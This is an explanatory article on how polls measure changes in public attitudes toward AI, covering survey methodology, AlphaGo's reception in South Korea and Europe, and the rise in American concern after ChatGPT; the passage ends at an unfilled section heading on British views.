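# Public attitudes toward AI after major capability releases, 2015 to 2026

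## How can polls show that opinion of AI has changed?

Public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do work once thought to need a human mind, covers whether people expect benefit or harm, how much they worry, and what they want governments to do. Pollsters have measured it since at least 1987, when the American firm Cambridge Reports asked whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm. About 20% of Americans expected more good, 39% more harm, and 29% roughly equal amounts of each. Such polls have since multiplied, and by January 2024 AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) listed 45 high-quality surveys of Americans alone.

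To show that opinion has changed, a pollster has to ask comparable people the same question on at least two dates. Most pollsters ask only once, so few of these surveys can show change. Long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are therefore rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out.

The shortage matters because AI has advanced in public through capability releases, which are demonstrations or launches that show an AI system doing something new. The main ones since 2015 are these.

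- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.
- November 2022: the American company OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a freely downloadable model that reasons step by step before it answers.
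- July and August 2025: systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- 2026: the leading companies bring out several further generations of models, and in the second half of the year AI systems prove a run of long-open mathematical conjectures.

A chart of poll results with these dates marked on it can suggest that opinion changed after a release. How well the chart supports that conclusion depends on who answered the polls, how many people answered, and exactly what they were asked.

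### Fresh samples and returning respondents

Pollsters usually track opinion with a repeated cross-section, asking a new sample of the population the same question at each date. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a survey of this kind, repeated with a new national sample of 1,169 people in April and May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

A repeated cross-section shows how opinion has changed in a population, or a group within it, but not which individuals changed their minds. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* uses smoking as an example. Two surveys can show that fewer men smoke than before, but not how any one man's habit changed, because different men answered each time. This limitation matters most when opinion seems stable. If a tenth of the population turns against AI while another tenth warms to it, two cross-sections will show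 no overall change.

A panel study interviews the same people at each date, so it can detect both movements. It also gives better evidence about causes. Lipps (2021), in *Panel surveys*, explains why with an invented example about unemployment. Wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 10, runs 9, 8, 7 over three dates among people who keep their jobs, and 8, 6, 5 among people who lose theirs at the second date. A cross-section taken at the second date would show a gap of 2 points, which overstates the effect of losing a job because the people who lost theirs were already a point lower at the first date. Their score then fell by 2 while everyone else's fell by 1, so unemployment accounts for only 1 point. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead in the same way. If users worry less, that may be because relaxed people were the first to try it.

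Members drop out of panels, and if those who leave differ from those who stay, the estimate of change is biased. Members may also answer differently because they have answered before, which survey researchers call panel conditioning.

Dropout and repeated questioning both caused problems for *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), which followed a sample of Dutch adults through 2023. Of the 2,216 people recruited, 1,128 took part in the fifth and last wave. The researchers also removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT in one wave and said they hadn't in a later one, since some respondents might have learned that answering "no" let them skip the follow-up questions. Among those who remained, views of ChatGPT's effect on society grew slightly more positive over the year. This is useful evidence about the months after ChatGPT's launch,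 but it can't show the effect of the launch itself, because the researchers first asked about ChatGPT in January and February 2023, when it was already available.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington and one of the most cited American sources, draws its samples from a standing pool called the American Trends Panel. Many of the same people therefore answer year after year, but Pew publishes the results as percentages of all adults, so readers can use them only as they would use a repeated cross-section. Pew's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?* identifies dropout and the effects of repeated questioning as risks, and describes yearly recruitment of new members as the remedy for dropout.

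### Random selection and volunteers

Both designs also need a way to choose people. In a probability sample, the pollster selects them at random, so that nearly everyone in the population has a chance of being included. Pew Research Center now recruits its panel by writing to households chosen at random from the US Postal Service's list of residential addresses, and nobody can volunteer. In an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves, often through an advertisement and for a small reward. The pollster then weights the answers so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education.

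Weighting can't repair insincere answers. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of US respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 3% agreed when Pew asked its random panel the same question a month later. In an earlier test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 had said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew attributes such answers to people who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward.

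Errors in opt-in polls are largest for rare opinions and for young adults, but Pew Research Center acknowledges that these polls can forecast elections about as well as others. This suggests a rough rule for AI polling. If an opt-in poll finds that 60% of people hold some view, that figure is probably roughly right, but a figure of 8% may be mostly noise.

Opt-in surveys can still be of some use for tracking change. *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom* uses a British government tracker of attitudes to data and AI, which surveyed different paid volunteers in the summer of 2022 and in June 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. If the same sort of people volunteered both times, their bias would cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other. It is reasonable to hope that they did, but nobody can verify this from the answers alone. The paper also had to omit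 the tracker's first wave, from 2021, because its questions were similar but not the same.

### Monmouth's two polls

The Monmouth University Polling Institute polled a random sample of 1,005 American adults about AI by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. In the last week of January 2023, it repeated nine of the opinion questions with a new sample of 805. AlphaGo's match and the launch of ChatGPT both took place between the two polls.

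| Share giving the negative answer | 2015 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do society more harm than good | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Thinking machines will hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% | +2 |
| Bad idea: armed drones that choose targets | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Bad idea: robotic nurses | 65% | 64% | −1 |
| Bad idea: self-driven delivery trucks | 67% | 62% | −5 |
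| Bad idea: machines for risky jobs such as mining | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Bad idea: machines overseeing nuclear plant safety | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% | +11 |

Some of these differences would appear even if no American had changed their mind, because each poll reached a different thousand or so people. The margin of error describes how large these chance variations tend to be. A margin of 3 points at 95% confidence means that if the pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within 3 points of the true figure for the population. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 0.98 divided by the square root of n. With 1,005 people, that is 3.1 points, the margin Monmouth reported in 2015.

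Monmouth reported a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points for its 2023 poll of 805 people, while the formula for a simple random sample gives only 3.5. The reported margin is larger because it includes the design effect, which is the precision lost when pollsters give extra weight to people who are hard to reach. Monmouth described its 2015 margin as "unadjusted for sample design". After the adjustment, the 805 interviews from 2023 give about as precise a result as 300 from a simple random sample.

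To judge a change, one needs the margin for the difference between the two polls. The samples are separate, so their errors sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes offset. Adding 5.7 to 3.1 would assume the worst every time. The correct rule is to add the squares and take the square root:

margin of the difference = √(5.7² + 3.1²) = √(32.5 + 9.6) ≈ 6.5 points

If the 2015 poll had the same design effect as its successor, its true margin of error was closer to 5.1 points, and the margin of error for the difference between the two polls rises to about 7.6 points, which is the safer figure to use.

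The share expecting more harm than good fell by 1 point, which is well inside either margin. With a margin of 7.6 points, the two polls are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 9 points to a rise of nearly 7, so they rule out a very large shift but don't show that opinion stayed the same.

Worry about human existence rose by 11 points, which is more than both margins of error. The true rise is plausibly between about 3 and 19 points, so it is much clearer that worry rose than by how much. Most of the change was at the ends of the scale, where "very worried" rose from 16% to 25% and "not at all worried" fell from 27% to 16%.

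Comparing answers to nine questions raises the chance that at least one will appear to show a change when there was none. If nothing had changed and the questions were unrelated, the probability that at least one difference would cross the 95% line is about 37%. An 11-point difference is still good evidence of a change, since with a margin of 7.6 points, luck would produce one that large only about once in 200 comparisons. The 9-point rise in opposition to armed drones is weaker evidence, because luck would produce a difference that large about once in 50 comparisons, which is not very surprising among nine questions.

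The margin of error also leaves out errors that don't come from sampling, such as those caused by confusing questions or by people who never answer the phone. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the real margin was 6 to 7 points, compared with the 3 that pollsters usually quote. If two polls each had a margin of 7 points, the margin for the difference between them would be just under 10, and the rise in existential worry would still exceed it. This test is probably too strict, because an error that occurs in both polls cancels out when they are compared.

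### Eight years and many possible causes

Americans were very likely more worried about AI threatening human survival in January 2023 than in April 2015, but the two polls can't show whether ChatGPT, released eight weeks before the second poll, caused the increase. The results would look the same if worry had jumped after AlphaGo's victory and stayed up, risen by a point or so a year, or peaked in 2019 and already been falling when ChatGPT arrived. The dates do rule out GPT-4, which came out six weeks after Monmouth finished polling, and all later releases.

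Other pollsters asked about the danger in the years between Monmouth's polls, but they worded their questions differently. AI Impacts' collection includes a 2017 Morning Consult poll, in which 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and a 2018 Brookings survey, in which 32% called AI a threat to humans and 24% called it no threat. Neither result can therefore show when Monmouth's figure rose from 44% to 55%.

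The limited evidence in Monmouth's own breakdowns does not favour publicity as a simple explanation for the change. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about recent AI developments rose from 12% to 35%, but in both years people who had heard a lot were about as worried for humanity as people who had heard little or nothing. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 45%, while existential worry rose only from 42% to 46%. Among those aged 55 and over, worry rose from 49% to 61%. The age groups are small, and the margins of error for changes within them are well above 10 points, so the contrast between them is weak evidence at most.

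The polls themselves also changed. In 2015 interviewers reached 70% of respondents on landlines, and in 2023 only 35%. Question order may have mattered too. Going by the numbering in the published questionnaires, both polls asked about harm, jobs and quality of life early, before mentioning any particular products, and asked about human existence near the end. In 2015 the question about human existence directly followed five examples of possible uses. By the time respondents reached it in 2023, they had also heard about ChatGPT, news articles written by machines, students cheating, facial recognition, and a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs. Those topics may have made some people more anxious. Opinion barely moved on the three early questions. This doesn't prove that question order produced the 11-point rise, which would be a large effect for order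 alone, but it does show that identical wording isn't enough to make two polls fully comparable.

More polls would help. Polls taken shortly before and after a release leave less time for other causes to affect opinion, and a long series shows whether opinion was already changing. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends patience because two polls are almost always too few to measure a change reliably, while a steady drift across many can be convincing even when each step is within the margin of error. A series can also show a reversal that two polls taken far apart would miss. *Americans Cool Toward AI*, from the polling company Gallup, reports that its research with Bentley University found American attitudes improving for a time and then worsening again by 2026. Even polls taken just before and after a release don't show whether people reacted to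 the release itself or to the news coverage and warnings that came with it.

### The wording of the question

Everything so far assumes that the question stayed the same. Changing it can shift results far more than a capability release plausibly could. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Less than three months later, according to AI Impacts, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found 49% expecting more good and 31% more harm, but it used its own question and an online sample. GPT-4 was released between the two polls, yet polls that kept their wording showed nothing like this 40-point rise in optimism.

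In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026), founder of the data website Our World in Data, examined how much such differences matter. The paper uses five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples: Pew's from June, Gallup's from May, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's from June and July, Quinnipiac University's telephone poll from March, and Ipsos's survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from October.

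The answer options made a large difference. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. 37% chose the middle answer, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Gallup's question also has a middle answer, and only 9% chose the positive one. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 34% said good while 55% said harm. Many people who mildly favour AI seem to choose a middle answer when there is one. The questions also cover different subjects, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap.

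Roser concludes that Americans with a negative view outnumber those with a positive one however the pollster asks, and all five surveys support this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a similar result from an earlier wave, in February and March 2026, when 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. The ratio of negative to positive views ranges from about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's survey to nearly six to one in Pew's, so any single ratio partly reflects the questions asked.

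A summary of a poll can also differ from the question the poll asked. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Roser restates this as 73% believing that there is a risk. The two are close, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. Monmouth found 55% in 2023, but it asked about being "worried" that machines could "eventually" threaten the human race, so the two polls do not show an 18-point rise.

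Even a single pollster's trend line may include a change in question wording. When Pew first asked about concern and excitement over AI, in November 2021, the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they are "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. The current version, printed with the latest results in Pew Research Center (2026), has no such introduction and refers only to "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options are the same, and Pew presents the results as one trend, in which the share more concerned than excited rises from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

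A 15-point rise in samples of several thousand people is far larger than chance would produce, and the dropped sentence is unlikely to explain most of it. But the sentence's examples, recognising speech and pictures, are unthreatening and may have kept concern down in 2021. A split sample, with half the respondents given each version on the same day, would measure the effect. Without one, comparisons between readings that share the current wording are safer than any that start from 2021, but they leave out Pew's reading from before ChatGPT existed.

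## Did AlphaGo change what people thought of AI?

Monmouth's two polls are too far apart to show how AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 affected opinion. Nobody seems to have run a survey about AI just before the match and repeated it just after, in South Korea or anywhere else. But there is plenty of evidence of how South Koreans reacted to the match, and a European series on attitudes to robots includes polls from before and after it.

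### The match in Seoul

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and there are too many possible positions for any computer to check them all. AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in human games and from many games against itself, and used what it learned to guide its search for good moves. It had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, the previous October, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *The King of Go meets his match in a computer*, experts expected Lee Sedol to be a far tougher opponent.

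The result surprised AI researchers too. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, wrote that a few months earlier most of them would have predicted that such a win was about a decade away. AI researcher Stuart Russell told Conn that nothing in AlphaGo's design was radically new, and that existing techniques might be more powerful than people had thought. If unexpected capabilities can change public opinion, AlphaGo's win had a good chance of doing so, at least in countries where people were following the match.

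AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew attention in South Korea, which has two 24-hour television channels devoted to Go and a university that offers a degree in the game. After Lee lost the second game, the Kyunghyang newspaper asked whether an age of machines overwhelming humans had begun, and a lawyer accused DeepMind of insulting the game's 2,600-year history. But the Los Angeles Times reporter in Seoul found more admiration than resentment. The governing party's floor leader came away from the match wanting laws that would help the country build similar technology. Less than two weeks later, Conn, citing news reports, wrote that many South Koreans now feared AI even more. These are journalists' impressions, and both may be accurate, since people can admire and fear the same machine.

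*Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper for the main academic conference on how people use computers, reports interviews with 22 people about the match and how their view of AI changed as they experienced it. The interviewees tended to treat AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and they feared that it might come back as a threat to human existence. The match therefore prompted such fears in some people who followed it, but 22 interviews can't show how common those fears were.

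### The "AlphaGo shock" and the government

Koreans soon called the reaction the "AlphaGo shock". Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, compared what experts and the media expected of AI before and after the match. Maeng describes the match as the first time the whole of Korean society saw what AI could do. The discussion spread further because people connected it with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase the World Economic Forum had promoted just before the match to describe the combined effect of AI, robotics and other new technologies. Maeng argues that both terms were vague, and that people with different aims used this vagueness to keep the discussion of AI growing.

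According to Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*, the South Korean government quickly overhauled its research strategy after the match and pledged one trillion won over five years, or roughly $900 million at the time. It also planned to train 6,500 experts in new industries and put 20.2 billion won into joint AI projects with companies. President Park Geun-hye later lost office, but the next administration continued the policy.

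South Korea's programme is the clearest lasting consequence of the match, but it is only indirect evidence about public opinion, because a government can decide that its industry is falling behind without any change in what voters think. The Fourth Industrial Revolution was also already a fashionable idea when AlphaGo arrived, so South Korea might have adopted a similar programme anyway, perhaps later or with less money.

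Korea Exposé also reports two figures on public opinion from the year after the match. Nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the Fourth Industrial Revolution to shrink the job market, and 76% feared that technological change would threaten their own jobs. Both figures are high, but they come without earlier figures for comparison, and the first depends on a term that many people didn't understand. In a Hyundai Research Institute survey, 90% of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Ordinary respondents may not have known much more, and some were probably giving their view of the general economy.

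### What newspapers printed

Researchers can use newspaper archives to study the period before an event even if nobody ran a poll at the time. Soo-Sang Lee (2017), in *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, collected articles about AI from two Korean dailies, the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh*, from January 2016 to June 2017. Lee selected 1,210 passages from 525 articles and sorted them by subject. AlphaGo was the subject of 200 passages, but most of these were about Go contests, and only 36 dealt with the "AlphaGo shock". Another 58 covered the future of jobs, and 33 covered harmful side effects of AI. Many more, 305, covered practical uses of AI, from medicine to chatbots.

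Newspaper coverage of AI, a rough sign of public interest, had not died away a year after the Seoul match. The study's searches of the two papers' websites returned 1,032 articles mentioning AI for 2016 and 731 for the first half of 2017, an increase from 86 a month to about 122. Most of the increase was in the *Chosun Ilbo*, and AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 must account for part of it. It is harder to tell how much coverage there was before AlphaGo became famous, because the collection starts only about ten weeks before the Seoul match.

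The United States has a much longer record. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage. Discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009, seven years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about its effect on work had grown in recent years, as had hopes for its use in healthcare and education. These trends began before the match, though it may have added to them.

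Fast and Horvitz measured the content of one newspaper, despite their paper's title. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the result as growing public interest in AI. That is a reasonable guess, since editors try to print what readers want, but a newspaper's tone can differ widely from its readers' views. In 2015, for example, coverage in the *Times* was mostly optimistic about AI, while 42% of Americans said in a Monmouth poll that AI would do more harm than good.

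Brauner and colleagues describe a comparison by Curran, Sun and Hong (2019) of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the match. The Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening, which Curran and colleagues took as a sign of cultural differences in attitudes to AI. That may be right, but 57 articles are a small sample, and the two countries' newspapers differ in other ways, including how much the government controls them. The comparison also has no articles from before the match, so it can't show whether AlphaGo changed the tone in either country.

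### A British poll in the week of the match

During the AlphaGo match, the British Science Association, a charity that promotes public engagement with science, released a YouGov survey with more than 2,000 responses. Commentators soon linked the survey to the match. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 60% of respondents thought robots or AI programs would lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36% believed AI development threatens humanity's long-term survival. Views varied by use, with 70% wanting robots to monitor crops but 62% saying they would not trust them to fly a commercial aircraft.

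Conn discussed these results alongside AlphaGo's 4–1 victory and wrote that the match "did not help to ease fears of an AI takeover". Conn also described the 36% who believed that AI poses a threat as fearing that it *will* destroy humanity, which is a stronger claim.

The match almost certainly did not affect these answers. The news reports do not give the fieldwork dates, but Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), which repeated a Sky News story, appeared on 11 March, after two of the five games. All the respondents had therefore answered before AlphaGo won the match. Most or all of them probably answered before the first game, which was only two days before the article, because YouGov needed time to collect and weight the answers and the association needed time to prepare a release.

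Later fieldwork wouldn't have helped much, because the survey was a one-off. Two polls for the broadcaster Sky don't fill the gap, because they asked different questions from the survey and from each other. In the first, from September 2015, almost half of Britons were afraid that robots could wipe out humanity, as Rugg reports in *Survey Says*. In the second, from autumn 2016, 41% believed that robots will destroy humanity as we know it, according to City AM's *Paranoid about androids*. The survey asked whether AI poses a threat. The different questions could therefore explain the apparent fall in British fear before the match and its recovery afterward.

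A fourth question produced a far lower figure. In 2016, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% included robots or AI, according to YouGov's 2023 article on how many Britons see AI as a leading danger to humanity.

### European attitudes to robots, 2012 to 2017

The closest we have to a proper before-and-after comparison comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. It asked people in 27 member states about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, so the match took place between the second and third surveys. Each time, interviewers questioned a new random sample of about 26,800 people face to face. *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel, 2019) analysed all 80,396 interviews.

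The interviewers first defined a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner or a machine for search and rescue. AlphaGo, a program with no body that plays a board game, hardly fits this definition, so the surveys could detect an effect only if the match changed how people felt about machines more generally.

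The general score in the table combines answers to three questions: whether people view robots positively, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether robots are necessary for work that is too hard or dangerous for humans. The other rows show how comfortable people felt with particular uses. All scores run from 0 to 9, and higher scores are more favourable.

| Average score | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
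|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Having a robot assist you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Having a robot perform a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots providing care and company to elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The general score fell by 0.41 points in five years, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Gnambs and Appel class this as a small effect. Europeans still viewed robots more positively than negatively in 2017.

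Nearly half of the fall came before December 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The score dropped by 0.19 points in the first 33 months and by 0.22 in the next 27. At the earlier pace, it would have dropped by about 0.16 in the second period, leaving only about 0.06 for the match and everything else that was new after 2014. Chance alone could produce a gap of 0.05 even with simple random samples of this size, and Eurobarometer's more complicated samples are less precise. The match could have contributed more if attitudes would otherwise have levelled off.

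Comfort with a robot at work, by contrast, barely changed before December 2014 and then dropped by 0.83 points, by far the largest change in the table. The timing is consistent with an AlphaGo effect, but the other results don't fit very well. Over the same period, people became slightly more comfortable with robot surgery and driverless cars, which both involve trusting a machine with your life. If the match had made Europeans afraid of intelligent machines in general, those scores should have fallen too. Worry about jobs seems a better explanation, and people had many reasons for that besides AlphaGo.

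The survey questions may also have changed. Gnambs and Appel quote the question about people's general view as asking only about robots, but *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 European survey in which 61% had a positive view of AI *and* robots. Robohub reports that 70% had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. If the 2017 survey did add AI to the question, its result isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones. Gnambs and Appel checked that the three questions in the general score worked together in much the same way each year, so one of them is less likely to have greatly distorted the score. Their check doesn't cover the question about robots at work, and a change of wording might explain why those answers dropped suddenly after years of stability.

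Gnambs and Appel suggest that a technology's benefits attract people while it is remote, but its drawbacks weigh more as it gets closer. That would explain the decline without any single event. Other researchers had expected familiarity to make people less afraid. Eurobarometer's 2014 survey gives them some support. Robohub reports that 82% of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60% of people without it. But people who already like robots are probably more likely to use them, and opinion of robots across Europe was getting worse while they were becoming more common.

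The decline also varied by country. Between 2012 and 2017, general attitudes fell by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, hardly changed in Italy, and stayed level in Portugal. News of AlphaGo reached all four countries, so the match can't explain these differences on its own.

### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

Better surveys of opinion on AI itself appeared in 2018 and 2019, too late to show what people thought before AlphaGo but early enough to provide a baseline for opinion after ChatGPT. The first, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), was a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov ran from 6 to 14 June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford.

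YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its opt-in panel and kept the 2,000 who best matched a target sample on gender, age, race and education. The target sample came from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. YouGov then weighted the answers. Neither matching nor weighting can correct for an interest in technology, which might make someone both more likely to join an online panel and more favourable to AI.

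In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it, and 82% wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed. Their institute mostly just reported the results and advised caution in interpreting them.

The second survey covered South Korea, along with Australia, Canada, the United States, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Kelley and colleagues, a team from Google and the polling company Ipsos, questioned 10,005 people in July 2019, including 1,000 South Koreans. They too used online panels, with quotas for age and gender, and they warn that the results don't represent whole populations, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria. They let respondents decide what "artificial intelligence" meant. In an earlier American pilot, providing a definition had made little difference to answers.

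### South Korea three years later

The 2019 survey shows no sign that the match left South Koreans unusually frightened of AI. Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence", and 14% of South Koreans gave an answer that the researchers classed as worrying, compared with 30% to 33% of people in Australia, Canada, France and the United States. South Koreans were more likely than people in any of the other seven countries to mention AI's usefulness or to associate it with the future, though they were also the least likely to express excitement.

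A more direct question about the long term produced similar results. Among those who had heard of AI, 8% of South Koreans expected it to be mostly bad for society, compared with 17% of Americans, while 60% thought it could turn out either way. South Koreans did have specific worries, and 61% expected AI to weaken personal relationships, the highest figure in the survey.

This is evidence against the match having left a large, lasting fear, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. South Koreans may have been even less worried in 2015, in which case AlphaGo could have raised their concern and still left it below American levels. Or the fear that journalists and interviewers recorded in 2016 may have been real and then faded. Kelley and colleagues point to another influence, everyday familiarity with technology in a country that had more industrial robots per worker than any other.

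A lasting effect on awareness is more plausible. Of the 1,000 South Koreans in the survey, 99.5% had at least heard of AI, the highest share in the eight countries, compared with about 94% of Americans. South Koreans who join online panels would probably have heard of AI without the match, so AlphaGo can't fully explain the figure. Still, together with the continued newspaper coverage and the government's spending, it suggests that AlphaGo did more to make South Koreans pay attention to AI than to make them permanently afraid of it.

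The effect of AlphaGo's victory on public opinion of AI remains unknown in every country, including South Korea, where people followed the match most closely. South Korean polls that began in 2020 can't show what people thought before the match. A survey there from 2015 or earlier would settle much of this if it included a question about AI that a later pollster had repeated. Evidence is just as lacking elsewhere. Eurobarometer's questions were mainly about robots, and American and British pollsters didn't repeat their questions from around 2016 soon enough to measure a change. A large effect on European attitudes to robots in general looks unlikely because much of the decline in those attitudes came before the match.

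## Did Americans and Britons become more concerned after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is easier to study than AlphaGo's match because pollsters in the United States and Britain asked the public the same questions about AI before the launch and again in 2023. Americans became clearly more concerned between those surveys. Britons did too, but the size of the change depends heavily on the question.

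### Pew's 14-point rise

Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) gives the results of the first three surveys to include Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life.

| | 1–7 November 2021 | 12–18 December 2022 | 31 July–6 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
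| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| No answer | under 1% | 1% | 2% |
| People surveyed | 10,260 | 11,004 | 11,201 |

The rise from 38% to 52% is too large to be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for the August survey, and the December survey had the same margin. The margin for the difference between the two is therefore about 2 points, and the rise was 14 points.

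A change in wording can't explain the increase either, because Pew asked the question in the same words in December 2022 and August 2023, and the August survey still included the explanation of AI that Pew later dropped. Concern was again 52% in 2026, so nearly all of the 15-point rise since 2021 took place between those two surveys.

The 14-point increase in the mostly concerned share came from both of the other groups. The share giving the middle answer fell by 10 points and the excited share fell by 5, while the share giving no answer rose by 1. Individuals may have moved differently, though. The totals would look the same if 5% of adults had moved from excited to the middle answer and 14% from the middle to mostly concerned. Pew could trace individual changes, since at least 9,000 members of its panel must have answered both surveys, but its published totals show only the net change.

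### When the rise happened

Pew's December survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, so its 38% is a post-launch figure. Concern had risen one point since 2021, within the margin of error, and Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* described attitudes as "about the same" as a year earlier. The launch therefore had no large immediate effect on how Americans felt about AI.

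Most Americans had probably not heard of ChatGPT by the time of the December survey, so its results don't show that ChatGPT had no effect. In late January 2023, 54% still said they had heard nothing about it, and just 6% had used it, according to YouGov. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that by mid-March, 42% had still heard nothing and 14% had tried it. For most of the public, the December survey is a better measure of opinion before ChatGPT than after it.

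The rise must have come between mid-December and early August. It may not have got far by late January, when Monmouth found that about the same share of Americans expected more harm than good from AI as in 2015, though Monmouth asked a different question. The period also included the release of GPT-4 and public warnings from AI researchers, so Pew's surveys can't show which of these events mattered, or how much. Concern seems to have risen in a step. It was flat for the year before December 2022, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every later survey, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows.

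### Hearing more about AI

More Americans were hearing about AI as concern rose. Between December and August, the share who had heard or read a lot about it went from 26% to 33%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%.

The people who already knew most about AI were less worried than average, so learning more does not by itself explain the rise in concern. In December, 31% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If people had moved into the better-informed group and taken on its December views, overall concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, concern rose within both groups, to 47% and 58%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*.

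Newcomers can't plausibly account for the rise in concern among the best informed. If everyone who had heard a lot about AI by December had kept the same opinion, and everyone who joined them by August had been more concerned than excited, the group's figure would have reached only about 46%, a point below the actual result. Some people who were already following AI closely before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT almost certainly changed their minds.

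### A second American series

MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, commissioned two online surveys from the Harris Poll. The first ran from 3 to 7 November 2022, ending more than three weeks before ChatGPT was released. In that survey, 48% of 2,050 adults said they believed AI was safe and secure (MITRE, 2023). MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) gives 39% for July 2023, among 2,063 adults. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3 points, and the 9-point fall would be clear even with a much wider margin.

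MITRE's second survey found that 51% of men and 40% of women were more excited than concerned about AI, while two weeks later Pew found that only 10% of adults were. MITRE's respondents apparently had no middle answer, which probably explains much of the gap, as it does among the American polls of 2026. A small change of feeling could therefore move people out of Pew's middle group. Pew's 14-point increase shows that many Americans became more concerned, but not that each of them became much more concerned.

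### What Britons think might end humanity

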